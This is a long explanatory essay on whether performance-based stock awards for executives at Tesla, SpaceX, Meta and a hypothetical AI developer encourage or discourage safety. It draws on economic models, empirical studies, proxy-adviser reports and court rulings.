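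Suppose everything Northmere owns is worth $100 billion, and its new model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A $700 million precaution would halve that chance, preventing $5 billion of harm on average, so Northmere ought to take it. But Northmere can never pay more than $100 billion. If the law makes it pay for any accident, whether or not it was careful, the precaution cuts its expected bill from $1 billion to $500 million, so Northmere would spend $700 million to save $500 million.

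The result depends partly on the legal rule. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would accept the precaution as reasonable care, taking it frees Northmere from the whole expected bill of $1 billion, so the precaution is worth its $700 million cost. Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence for this reason, but it does not disappear. If the precaution cost $2 billion, Northmere would skip it under either rule, although society would still gain from it.

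Insurance alone does not solve the problem. Shavell pointed out that a company in this position has little reason to buy full liability cover, because the premium would reflect damages it would never have paid without insurance.

The project example leaves out some things that could narrow the gap. It counts only shareholders' profits as a benefit, but customers might gain too. For the project to be worthwhile for society, they would have to gain a little over $200 billion if it succeeded. Regulators can also stop a project before it does damage, and the executive could lose his reputation, his freedom or his life in a disaster on this scale. These restraints matter, but they aren't part of the pay plan.

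Other features of AI could widen the gap. If a criminal uses a model to help write malicious software, the victims may never learn which model it was, so the developer may pay nothing even when it has plenty of money. Harm spread across millions of people may also be too small for any one of them to sue over. In both cases the share price can stay high while the harm grows.

### Effort goes where the measurement is

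So far the executive has faced a single choice between two plans, but he influences safety mostly by allocating staff, computing power and his own attention. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 how pay can distort this kind of allocation.

In their model, an employee divides his effort between several tasks, and his employer can measure some tasks better than others. More work on one task makes work on another harder for him, so if the employer pays more for the task it can measure, he moves effort there from the task it cannot. In the extreme case, he cares only about how hard he works in total, not how he splits the work. Then even a small bonus for the measured task leads him to move all his effort to it.

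Holmström and Milgrom gave the example of teachers, who may spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching clear expression if their pay depends on pupils' test scores, because the tests don't measure those things. The employer may do best to pay a fixed salary, provided the employee will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. More generally, the harder it is to measure one important task, the weaker the rewards for the others should be.

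Investors can see an AI company's new models, benchmark scores and sales, but they find it much harder to see whether its engineers have tested those models properly for dangerous behaviour. A chief executive whose award depends on market value therefore gains from moving engineers from this testing to work that investors notice.

A good reply is that a share price is a much broader measure than a test score, because investors try to account for anything that could affect future profits. If they expect poor safety testing to cause lawsuits or lost customers, they will pay less for the shares now.

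Investors can reward a company for good security only if they can tell it from bad. For most of the companies they scored, Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that model weights were protected. Harm to outsiders that the company will never pay for would not lower the share price even if investors knew everything.

The multitask argument also suggests that market-value targets would change the kind of safety work a company does, as well as the amount. Safety work that improves the product can raise revenue, but customers are unlikely to notice that a company has reduced the chance of a rare catastrophe from one in 500 to one in 5,000. An executive with a market-value target may therefore spend generously on reliability and neglect rare dangers, and the company could still report a growing safety budget.

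Operating milestones have a similar weakness, because they count one aspect of a product and ignore others. SOC Investment Group's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2025) urged Tesla's shareholders to vote against Musk's award, partly because of its goal of 10 million subscriptions to Tesla's driving software. Tesla could meet that goal by cutting the price or including the software free with every car, even if the software never drove without supervision. SOC, which works with union-affiliated pension funds, objected that the goal was too easy. But the same tactic would also put the software in use in many more cars, where a fault could injure more people.

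Tesla's robot milestone raises a further concern because it counts only deliveries, so Musk gets no extra credit for making the robots safer first. DW's *Musk's trillion dollar pay deal hinges on humanoid robots* (2025) reported critics' warnings that the technology was not remotely ready. However, dangerous robots would probably sell badly, which limits how much he could gain from rushing them out.

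### When a delay costs a tranche

An award that pays out at a fixed market value can distort small decisions as well as large ones. Suppose the Northmere chief executive's award expires this month, and the company's market value is $139 billion. He will receive his next tranche of 250,000 shares if the value reaches $140 billion. If he launches the new model on schedule, investors will push the value up to $140 billion. If he delays the launch, the value will stay at $139 billion and he will lose those shares.

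He knows of a fault that investors are unaware of. If he launches without fixing it, there is a 5% chance of an accident that takes $30 billion off the company's value. The company would therefore be worth $138.5 billion on average if he launches now, compared with $139 billion if he fixes the fault first. Shareholders would prefer the delay because it leaves them $500 million better off on average, or 50 cents a share.

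The chief executive would lose a tranche worth an average of $34.6 million by delaying. Even if he owned 50 million shares, launching would cost him only $25 million on them. He would need about 69 million shares, or 7% of the company, before he lost more by launching than by delaying. A holding large enough to make him fear a collapse may still not stop him from taking a small extra risk when a tranche depends on it.

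The example depends on investors not knowing about the fault. If he disclosed it before launching, they would value the company at $138.5 billion and he would miss the target anyway. So he has a reason to keep quiet as well as to hurry, at least until the tranche is his.

Tesla's averaging periods and holding rules reduce this problem, but a target still counts as met if the company's value later falls. SOC Investment Group noted that Tesla reached the value required for the top target in Musk's 2018 award in about December 2020, and that its value had fallen 40% by December 2022. The fall shows that a company can meet a target and then lose much of the value the target was supposed to reward. It is not evidence of unsafe conduct, since share prices drop for many reasons.

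The incentive to avoid delays weakens when the executive is certain to pass the target or has no chance of reaching it, because a delay of a few months then doesn't change his award.

### What Tesla's critics objected to

Few people have argued directly that market-value targets make AI companies less safe, but others have made parts of the case. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned in an open letter that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They were writing about companies and asked for whistleblower protections, not changes to executive pay. The same year, the law professor Gabriel Weil applied the judgment-proof problem to AI. Because no developer could pay for a catastrophe afterwards, he proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

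Tesla's 2025 award attracted far more criticism than any other plan of this kind, and nearly all of it concerned shareholders' money and control. Both main proxy advisers, which recommend how investors should vote at company meetings, opposed the award. *Tesla shareholders should reject Musk’s $1 trillion pay package, ISS advises* (Carlson and Hull, 2025) reported that Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) had "unmitigated concerns" about its size and design. ISS pointed out that a main purpose of the award was to keep Musk's attention on Tesla, yet no term explicitly required this.

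ISS also called the grant's size "astronomical", according to Reuters, and valued it at $104 billion, against Tesla's estimate of $87.8 billion. It objected that the award could dilute other investors' holdings and pay huge sums even if Musk met only some of the goals. *Ars Technica*'s report, *Musk’s $1 trillion Tesla pay plan draws some protest*, quoted ISS's fear that such valuable tranches could weaken Musk's desire to achieve all of them. The safety concern is almost the opposite, that he might try too hard to meet the goals.

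One of ISS's objections to Musk's pay award at Tesla bears on safety. According to Electrek, ISS said the award "reduces the board's ability to meaningfully adjust future pay levels". If Tesla's robots turned out to be dangerous in a way nobody foresaw in 2025, the directors would have less room to change what they were paying Musk to do.

The other adviser, Glass Lewis, published a longer analysis, *Proxy Paper* (2025), objecting mainly to the award's cost, dilution and the board's discretion. Tesla estimated that the award was worth $8.8 billion a year, compared with a combined $6.7 billion in stock that 469 S&P 500 companies gave their chief executives in 2024. Glass Lewis also calculated that Musk might earn the first three tranches without meeting any operating milestones if the board used its power to excuse him after events outside Tesla's control.

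Glass Lewis came closest to the safety argument when it warned of "potentially perverse incentives" in the product goals, meaning that a company can chase production numbers at the expense of its finances. It thought the market-value targets would limit this because investors would react to unhealthy finances, but it noted that Musk could meet a product goal and its paired market-value target at different times. The same reasoning applies to safety, except that investors may react less to harm that falls on other people.

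Elsewhere in the same document, Glass Lewis lists product safety as a financially material topic for carmakers, but it does not discuss product safety in its analysis of the award. It also advised shareholders to reject the separate proposal to link executive pay to sustainability measures.

The harder targets that some investors wanted could make the safety problem worse. Glass Lewis calculated that Tesla needed to grow by only 6.9% a year over ten years to reach the first target, and it doubted that this was hard enough to justify such a large reward. SOC Investment Group also wanted targets of unprecedented rigour. But an executive who can reach a target through steady growth does not need to take large risks. If the board raised the first target from $2 trillion to $4 trillion, shareholders would pay less for ordinary success, but Musk would have more reason to take risks to reach the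 higher target.

The advisers' silence on safety is weak evidence against the argument. They work for investors, so they have no particular reason to object when a plan benefits shareholders at the public's expense. They would have more reason to object if they thought the award encouraged gambles that were bad for shareholders, and neither gave that risk much attention. Fortune (2025) criticised the award for letting Musk profit by lifting the share price with big promises and then delivering just enough, but it too focused on the cost to shareholders.

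Musk has defended the award on safety grounds. In a post quoted in Ashraf's *Elon Musk Justifies Newly Proposed $1T Pay Package*, he said it was about "having enough influence over Tesla to ensure safety if we build millions of robots". But Tesla could have given him that voting power without market-value targets. His argument also assumes that he would use the power to make Tesla more careful.

A better defence of Musk's award is that he already has a great deal to lose if Tesla takes a risk that goes badly for its shareholders. The shares he already held in 2018, excluding unexercised options, rose in value from about $11.8 billion when he received that year's award to $206.9 billion by September 2025. This defence follows the reasoning of Glass Lewis, which objected to his pay because those shares gave him ample incentive to build up the company without another grant.

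## The case that long-term stock awards protect safety

The companies that grant these awards defend them mainly as good for shareholders. A Meta spokesperson told CNBC, "This is a big bet," and said executives would collect only if Meta achieved huge success that benefited every shareholder, according to HR Brew's *Some Meta executives could see a $1B windfall under new compensation plan*. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, made the same point about Musk in a letter of 27 October 2025, included in Tesla's *Schedule 14A* (2025) of the same date.

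Tesla also gathered outside endorsements in its *Third-Party Commentary* (2025). In it, the law professor Robert Miller calculated that Musk would receive about $1 trillion for creating $7 trillion of new value, or 14% of it, and saw "no real downside for the shareholders". That overlooks the chance that Musk takes a large gamble that fails. None of the academics Tesla quoted mentioned safety, and one of them had advised the board committee that designed the award.

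In a CNBC interview, Denholm repeated Musk's argument that he needed enough votes to keep Tesla's AI safe, but said the board would have given him the votes without the pay if it could. To argue that the pay itself makes a company safer, defenders have to rely on other features of the awards: the long wait, the need to keep the public's trust, the operating milestones and the cost of leaving.

### Waiting years for the money

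Denholm stressed that Musk gets no economic value from the award for at least seven and a half years, even if he meets targets much sooner. Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022), in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, trace the idea of long waits to Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried, who proposed in 2004 that companies hold executives' stock in escrow for the long term. In 2018 the UK's governance code raised the minimum vesting period from three years to five. A year later the US Council of Institutional Investors suggested that stock might begin to vest after five years and finish after ten, even if the executive had left by then.

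The first tranche of Musk's Tesla award, worth about $7.6 billion at a share price of $550, shows how a delay before selling can encourage caution. If Musk could sell the shares on the day he earned them, a later disaster would cost him none of that money. Because he has to wait until 2033, a disaster that cut the price to $275, below the $334.09 deduction, and kept it there would leave the tranche worth nothing, while an ordinary shareholder would lose only half. The award therefore gives Musk a reason to take risks before he reaches a target and to avoid them afterwards.

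This matters less for Musk than for an executive who owns little stock. The same fall would cost him about $200 billion on an existing 20% stake, so the tranche adds only about 4% to his loss. However, he could sell some of his existing shares before bad news came out, which he cannot do with the tranche.

Suppose a Northmere executive holds $100 million of stock and launches a model with a hidden fault. Each year, if the fault is still hidden, it has a 10% chance of coming to light and halving the share price. The table shows how his expected loss depends on how long he has to hold the stock.

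| Years he must hold the stock | Chance the fault comes to light in time | Expected loss |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | $5 million |
| 3 | 27% | $14 million |
| 7.5 | 55% | $27 million |
| 10 | 65% | $33 million |

Extending the wait from three years to seven and a half roughly doubles his financial incentive to fix the fault. But his expected loss is zero with either wait if nobody traces the harm to Northmere, or if the harm takes 15 years to appear. He can never lose more than $100 million on this stock, even if the fault kills thousands of people.

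Meta's options expire after five years, so harm discovered in 2032 cannot reduce what its executives make from them. At Tesla, later harm could reduce the value of Musk's shares but would not undo a target already met.

The wait also applies only to the money. Denholm wrote that Musk values voting influence most, and he can vote each tranche's shares once he has earned them, according to investor slides in Tesla's *Schedule 14A* (2025) of 6 October. He would keep those votes after a later disaster unless he also lost his job. If Denholm is right about what Musk values, the long wait restrains him less than it appears to.

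### What executives do when their stock is about to vest

In January 2033, Musk will be two months from the date when his early tranches vest, and he may then care more about the share price that spring than about the next decade. Economists have studied executives who are this close to a vesting date.

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, examined 26,724 quarters of chief executives' pay and company investment, using pay data from 2006 to 2010. Executives tend to sell some stock when it vests, so the researchers looked at how much was due to vest in each quarter, which boards had mostly settled years earlier. Simply comparing executives who sold with those who held on could have been misleading, because an executive who expects trouble might both sell shares and cut spending.

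Companies slowed their investment when more of the chief executive's stock was vesting. For a one-standard-deviation increase in vesting stock, annual growth in research and capital spending fell by 0.2% of total assets, which is 11% of the average investment rate and about $1.8 million at the median company. These companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance in the same quarter, and chief executives tended to sell stock shortly afterward.

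Like research, safety testing costs money now and brings benefits later, if at all. An executive who cuts research before selling his shares might cut testing too. This is an inference, since the researchers did not measure safety spending.

The cuts might also have been sensible, if the executives had been spending too much before. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found no improvement in costs or sales growth at the same time, which is evidence against a general drive for efficiency. However, they could not observe whether the cancelled projects were any good.

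Edmans, Fang and Huang studied share buybacks and acquisitions because they could follow the share price after each one. From 2006 to 2015, a one-standard-deviation increase in vesting stock raised the chance of a buyback in a given month by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 24.5%. It raised the chance of announcing an acquisition by 0.2 points, from 5.7%.

The shares then did slightly worse than the market. After buybacks, the same increase in vesting stock was associated with returns 0.44% lower in each of the first two years and 0.19% lower in the third. After acquisitions, returns were about 0.25% lower in each of the first two years. Chief executives also sold their own shares soon after announcing buybacks, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought the shares were cheap. These effects are small, but they suggest that some executives raise the share price before they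 sell, at the expense of shareholders who stay. A 2020 study by Moore also found the link with buybacks in a smaller sample of large companies.

Ladika and Sautner (2019), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, reached a similar result using a different method. When a US accounting rule was about to make unvested options reduce reported profits, hundreds of companies let executives' options vest early. The timing depended on when each company's financial year ended, which had nothing to do with its prospects. Chief executives whose options vested early cut investment, reported higher short-term earnings and then sold more stock.

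This is good evidence that executives behave differently when they can soon sell their stock, but weaker evidence that a very long wait makes them careful. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found no significant link between investment and how much unvested stock an executive held. One possible reason, which they cite from theory, is that an executive with a lot of unvested stock may take short-term actions to avoid being fired and losing it.

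The terms of a pay plan can also raise or lower the safety risk around vesting dates. Musk's early tranches all vest on one date, although Tesla's five-year holding rule would stop him from selling most of any tranche he earned after March 2028. Meta's restricted stock units vest quarterly, which avoids a single large payday but gives executives shares to sell every three months.

### When shareholders vote for longer-term pay

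Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value*, tested more directly whether long-term pay changes a company. They collected 808 shareholder proposals from 1997 to 2012 for more long-term executive pay, such as restricted stock. Companies where such a proposal wins 50.1% of the vote are probably much like those where it wins 49.9%, so Flammer and Bansal could treat close votes almost as a random experiment. Only 65 votes fell within five percentage points of the threshold.

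Narrow approval raised the share price by an estimated 1.14% on the day of the vote, compared with narrow rejection. Research spending rose afterwards. Profits dipped slightly at first, though the dip was not statistically significant, and two to four years later the return on assets was 0.9 percentage points higher. Defenders of long-term pay would expect this pattern, because the companies appear to have accepted early costs for later gains.

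The results are less encouraging on safety. Flammer and Bansal used an index that counts only a company's good practices towards different groups, so a company that injured its customers would not lose points. The score for treatment of employees rose by 0.39 points in the later years, and the environmental score by 0.17. The customer score, which is probably the closest to product safety, rose by only 0.016, well within the margin of error.

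The companies' research also became more adventurous. The share of patents in areas new to the company rose by 4.7 percentage points, and a larger share of patents were either great successes or failures. An AI company with a longer horizon might likewise spend more on safety research, or more on ambitious systems whose dangers nobody understands yet. The study does not show which is more likely, and it did not compare three-year waits with ten-year waits.

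### Losing the public's trust

A company is unlikely to multiply in value if its customers leave or regulators stop it from selling its products. Tesla was worth about $1.08 trillion when it granted Musk's award, so its value needs to grow by about 23% a year to reach $8.5 trillion by September 2035. If a scandal kept its value flat for the first two years, the required growth rate would rise to about 29% a year after that. A six-month delay for more testing would raise the rate only to about 24%, even if the company's value did not grow during the delay.

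An executive who wants the top tranche therefore has a reason to protect the company's reputation. The strength of that reason depends on how likely a scandal is. Suppose the six-month delay would certainly prevent the scandal, and he wants to lose as little time as possible. He should delay if the chance of a scandal is above 25%, because a 25% chance of losing two years is an average loss of six months. If the chance is only 5%, launching without the delay sets him back about five weeks on average, so he launches.

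A worse scandal would justify delay at a lower probability. If it halved Tesla's value, the company would need about 3.4 years to recover at 23% growth, so he should delay if the chance of the scandal were above 15%. But the disasters that worry AI researchers most may have a chance of 1% or less, and the fear of losing time does little to prevent disasters that unlikely.

A company can also be punished for a decision months after making it. Bazaarvoice, which sells software for online customer reviews, bought its main competitor in June 2012. According to Edmans, Fang and Huang, its share price rose above $20 and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. In January 2013 the US Department of Justice sued Bazaarvoice under competition law. The company had to sell the competitor, and its shares fell below $7.

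Investors did not expect the lawsuit. None of the analysts who wrote about the purchase raised the competition risk, although executives had written internally that it would leave them with no other competitors. A long holding period would have helped by exposing the insiders to the fall in the share price. If they sold at about $20, holding the same shares until the price reached $7 would have cost them nearly $60 million and left them with roughly $32 million.

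The argument from trust therefore depends on executives having to wait before they sell their stock. Regulators and customers can punish a company for a safety failure, but an executive loses money on his stock only if he still owns it and investors mark the company down. Investors may not do so if customers keep buying. Edmans, Fang and Huang also cite a 2018 study by Van Alfen, which found that vesting stock harms a company's reputation in its product markets. Executives who are close to selling may care less about the trust needed to reach a distant target.

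### Products that work and can legally be sold

Operating milestones give an executive another reason to make products safe, because unsafe ones may never reach the market. Denholm told CNBC that Tesla has to satisfy local regulators in each city before it can offer robotaxis there. She called safety the company's first priority for its vehicles and said it still put a safety driver in the passenger seat.

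A large fleet would make a poor safety record hard to hide. If 1 million robotaxis each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 50 billion miles. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet that was no safer would be involved in about 600 deaths a year. Regulators would quickly notice a much higher number. A milestone can discourage frequent harms like these because they would appear long before 2035.

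The profit milestones also require products that people want to buy. According to Tesla's slides, its adjusted EBITDA was about $15 billion in the year to June 2025. The lowest profit milestone is more than three times that amount, and the highest is about 26 times. Recalls and lawsuits would make both milestones harder to reach.

However, Musk doesn't need the new AI products for nine of the 12 tranches, and the "Covered Event" clause may excuse him if regulators block those products. He can also try to get the rules relaxed, which may be quicker than making the product safer. Denholm predicted that the technology for unsupervised driving would be ready before the regulations were, and an executive who believes that will see the regulator as the obstacle.

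This argument also depends on a regulator with the power to block a release. A developer in the United States generally does not need official approval to release a language model, so a milestone based on users or revenue would not require the model to pass an independent safety test. Neither of Musk's SpaceX awards has a milestone for xAI's Grok models, and Meta's options have no operating milestones.

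### Keeping experienced leaders

Executives usually forfeit unvested stock if they leave, which gives them a financial reason to stay. Denholm warned that Musk might give up his executive post if shareholders rejected the award. Ani Huang, who runs the Center on Executive Compensation, told HR Brew that awards like Meta's can help keep a team together even if they never pay out. Experienced leaders may know more about how their products fail, and a sudden departure could disrupt safety work.

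The early vesting that Ladika and Sautner studied also shows how much unvested stock affects departures. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) examined 723 companies that moved option vesting forward by an average of 19 months. A chief executive who left could keep about $800,000 more in options than before. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of options that vested early raised chief executives' voluntary departure rate from 5% to 21.2%.

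These departures hurt the companies. Their share prices fell 1.5% relative to expectations around the announcements, and they took 106 days longer to find a permanent replacement than other companies that lost their chief executives.

Stock seems to delay ordinary employees' departures only briefly. Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, found that option holders' quit rate rose by between 88% and 239% shortly after vesting. They estimated that the options had delayed departures by three to five months. Executives with billions at stake may wait longer, but a company that relies on unvested stock to keep its safety engineers could lose several soon after the same vesting date.

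None of these researchers measured whether companies with longer-serving leaders have fewer accidents, and awards that retain careful executives also retain careless ones. In her letter, Denholm also argued for keeping Musk on competitive grounds. She wrote that companies were racing to be first to market with new AI technology, and that Tesla could not risk losing the person most likely to make it the leader.

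High exit costs can also silence a careful executive. Suppose Northmere's chief technology officer thinks a model is unsafe and the chief executive insists on releasing it. Her resignation would warn the board and the public, but she would lose $50 million of unvested stock. She may stay and argue from inside, where she might do more good, or she may keep quiet until the stock vests.

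## The case that control and competition matter more than pay

The third view of these awards is that a founder with a large existing stake will act much the same with or without a new award, and that safety depends more on who can overrule him and how much pressure he faces from rivals. Elon Musk, for example, had a fortune of $839 billion on 20 May 2026, according to a Forbes figure reported by CTV News. Another billion dollars would hardly change his life, and he already gains or loses billions when Tesla's or SpaceX's shares move.

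### Did Musk need the 2018 award?

Lawyers argued a version of this question for more than seven years in *Tornetta v. Musk*, the shareholder lawsuit over Tesla's 2018 award to Musk. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, claimed that Musk had used his control over the board to obtain excessive pay. In January 2024, Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, agreed and cancelled the award.

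Musk had only 21.9% of Tesla's votes in 2018, but the trial court found that he controlled the deal that set his pay. He sped up and slowed down the board's work as he wished. The court saw no evidence that the directors had bargained with him over the award's size, and they had not compared it with pay at similar companies. Some of the people negotiating for Tesla were also close to him. One director regularly went on holiday with Musk's family, and the general counsel had been his divorce lawyer. Shareholders had approved the award with 73% of the vote, but the court held that Tesla had not told them enough about these ties.

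The trial court also doubted that Tesla needed the award. Musk's existing stake gained more than $10 billion for every $50 billion added to Tesla's market value, and he had said he did not intend to leave. The court faulted the directors for never asking whether they had to pay him more to keep him and meet Tesla's goals.

The figures support the court's view of the early tranches. Each tranche gave Musk options on 1% of Tesla's shares, at an exercise price equivalent to a market value of about $59 billion. When Tesla reached $100 billion, the first tranche was worth about $0.4 billion, while his existing stake had gained about $9 billion. But the trial court valued the whole award at up to $55.8 billion, and his stake would gain about $129 billion if Tesla reached the top target. The award therefore added more than two-fifths to his possible gain, which is not trivial even if he would have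 worked hard without it.

In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's award in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation*. The justices had "varying views" on whether Musk and the directors had breached their duties, so they ruled only on the remedy. Cancelling the award would have left Musk unpaid for the six years he had worked to meet its targets. The court called his existing stake a "powerful incentive", but said it could not replace the pay Tesla had promised him. As Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk’s Pay Package* points out, the court did not address whether Musk was a controlling shareholder.

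The reversal does little to weaken the argument from founders' wealth, because Tesla can owe Musk the money even if it did not change how he acted. Neither court examined whether the award made Tesla more or less safe.

One difficulty with the argument is that founders can build their stakes partly from earlier awards. The Delaware Supreme Court recounts that Tesla gave Musk options on 8% of its shares in 2009 and another 5% in 2012. Each tranche of the 2012 award required Tesla, then worth $3.2 billion, to add $4 billion of market value. An award that is small next to a founder's stake today may make up much of that stake ten years later.

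Musk's stake is also far above the 1.6% that was enough to deter the executive in the earlier example, but it deters him only from gambles that hurt shareholders. The wealth argument is a reason to worry less about his new award, but not about his stock ownership.

### Awards that come with votes

Musk has asked for control more openly than for money. In January 2024 he wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of its votes. He said that share would give him influence but still let other shareholders overrule him, and that without it he would prefer to build products outside Tesla. He could carry out that threat because he had already founded xAI.

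*Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025), a client note from the pay consultancy Meridian, explains that Tesla's board set up a special committee to address Elon Musk's concerns. The committee chose an award that could give him up to 12% of Tesla's voting shares. Musk has defended the award as a way to keep the company's robots safe.

But he can vote each tranche only after he earns it. A founder who wanted only control, not money, would therefore have the same reason to push Tesla's value past $2 trillion.

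Shareholders now have less power to challenge such an award in court. Tesla moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and under its bylaws shareholders must own 3% of the company to sue on its behalf. When Tesla granted the 2025 award, 3% was worth about $32 billion, so Tornetta's nine shares would not have qualified him to sue. Tesla reported that in November 2025 shareholders rejected a proposal to repeal the threshold, by about 1.82 billion votes to 611 million.

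Musk has far more power at SpaceX, as Semafor noted when the company published its listing documents. He held 85.1% of the votes before the share sale, according to CTV News, but only about 42% of the equity, according to Fortune (2026). The two figures differ because SpaceX has two classes of stock. Each Class A share, which SpaceX sold to the public, has one vote, and each Class B share has ten. Musk owns more than 90% of the Class B shares.

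The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected to a second layer of control, under which Class B holders elect 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share exists. Removing Musk as chief executive or chairman also requires a majority of the Class B shares, the Miami Herald reported, so nobody can dismiss him without his consent. Shareholders with a complaint must go to arbitration and cannot bring a class action.

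Rallies' *SpaceX Grants Musk 1.3B Super-Voting Shares in $175B Compensation for $75B IPO* reports that the unvested SpaceX shares Musk can already vote are also Class B shares. By a rough calculation that assumes 13 billion total shares, they carry about a fifth of all SpaceX votes. Without them, Musk's share of the votes would fall only from 85% to about 82%, so he does not need them to control the company today.

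The unvested awards could matter much more if Musk sold his other stock. In most companies with two classes of stock, a Class B share becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it. If SpaceX's shares work this way and Musk sold everything except the unvested awards, he would still hold about three-quarters of the remaining Class B shares, enough to choose most of the board. He would then control an AI developer without the existing stake that is supposed to make him careful. There is no sign that he plans to do this.

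This much control can help or harm safety. If Musk held back a Grok model for a year, angry investors could not replace him, and the directors could not replace him if he released it against his engineers' advice. So his own view of the danger would probably matter more than the terms of his awards.

### When a rival is close behind

Even a founder with complete control has to consider what rivals will do. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a simple model of this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016).

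Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, every team gets zero. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

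Suppose two teams both know that the leader's skill exceeds the rival's by 0.2. If the leader takes care *s*, the rival can overtake it by taking care just below *s* − 0.2, and its expected payoff equals the care it takes. If the rival lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The rival will overtake if *s* − 0.2 is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* being greater than 0.2/*e*. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore keep its level of care at or below 0.2/*e*.

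| How much the rival minds losing (*e*) | Most care the leader can take | Chance of disaster |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 80% |

In this case, the leader takes less care because of how the rival feels about losing, regardless of the leader's own pay. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams can raise the risk. More surprisingly, the risk grows as teams learn more about each other's abilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has to take less care to stay ahead.

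The model does not include pay, but pay could affect *e*. A hired executive might be fairly content to see a careful rival win, with an *e* of 0.2. If he then receives an award that is worthless unless his own company captures the market, his *e* might rise to 0.8, and the leading company would have to cut its care from 1 to 0.25. A founder whose fortune and reputation already depend on winning may have a high *e* before the board grants him an award. These values are illustrations, and nobody has measured *e* for a real executive.

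The model also exaggerates the pressure on today's companies because it assumes one race with one winner, whereas several AI developers have sold competing AI systems for years. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows that a company can stop some of its most advanced work without waiting for its rivals to stop too.

### Profit pressure at companies with a mission

OpenAI has raced to release models and taken enormous sums from investors, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, has no known stock award. If executive stock were the main cause of haste, OpenAI should have been one of the slower companies.

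Legal scholars and economists have described how a company can lose its social aims even if its leaders share them. In 2017, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called one way this happens "amoral drift". Suppose most of Northmere's shareholders want it to keep an expensive safety programme. A bidder plans to scrap the programme and can therefore offer a little more than the shares are worth now. Each small shareholder knows his own sale will not decide the outcome, so he may as well take the higher price. The bidder wins, although the shareholders would have voted to keep the programme.

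"Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance", published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, applied this idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies adopted unusual structures to restrain the profit motive. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and Anthropic gave the power to choose most of its directors to a trust whose members own no Anthropic stock. The article argues that such structures may fail. AI companies need a few highly skilled people and huge amounts of money and computing power, and those who supply them can push a company towards profit without controlling its board.

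OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but it could not run the company without its staff. After the dismissal, more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

This episode is good evidence that control on paper can differ from control in practice, but weaker evidence that pay doesn't matter. OpenAI's employees owned stakes in the company, and Altman's dismissal put at risk an upcoming sale of some of those stakes at a valuation of around $86 billion. Many employees also trusted Altman more than the board, and nobody can separate the two motives. But even when a chief executive owns no stock, a high valuation can still influence the company through everyone else who does.

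### Paying an executive to make rivals back off

The main reply to the competition argument is that owners may choose executive pay because of its effect on rivals. John Vickers developed this idea, known as strategic delegation, in 1985. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd extended it in 1987, as did Steven Sklivas separately. They showed that owners can sometimes earn more profit by rewarding a manager for something other than profit, such as sales, because rivals compete less hard when they see that the manager will be aggressive.

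Suppose Northmere has one rival, an invented company called Eastholm. Each model they release earns $12 billion, less $1 billion for every model the two companies release that year, because customers have more to choose from. If both chief executives maximise profit, each company releases four models and earns $4 billion from each, for a total of $16 billion.

Northmere's owners now change their chief executive's pay so that he acts as if every release were worth an extra $3 billion. Eastholm knows that he will release more models and that its own will earn less as a result, so it cuts back to three releases, while Northmere makes six. Each model now earns only $3 billion, but Northmere's six earn $18 billion in total.

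| Which company rewards extra releases | Northmere's releases | Eastholm's releases | Northmere's profit | Eastholm's profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 4 | 4 | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| Northmere only | 6 | 3 | $18 billion | $9 billion |
| Both | 5 | 5 | $10 billion | $10 billion |

Eastholm's owners can do the same, which raises their profit from $9 billion to $10 billion. Each company is better off rewarding extra releases whatever the other does, but when both do it, each makes $6 billion less than if neither did. The public gets ten new models a year instead of eight. If every release carries the same small chance of a serious accident, the expected number of accidents rises by a quarter, and would rise further if the companies also spent less time testing each model.

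The strategy works only if rivals know the pay terms and believe they will last. Tesla, SpaceX and Meta have published theirs, although boards can change an award later, as Corpay's did. Rivals must also respond by retreating. Fershtman, Judd and Sklivas found that when companies compete on price, owners prefer less aggressive managers, because a price cut leads rivals to cut prices too. An AI race may be closer to price competition. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when one team takes less care, its rival has a reason to do the same, so owners would have less to gain from an aggressive executive.

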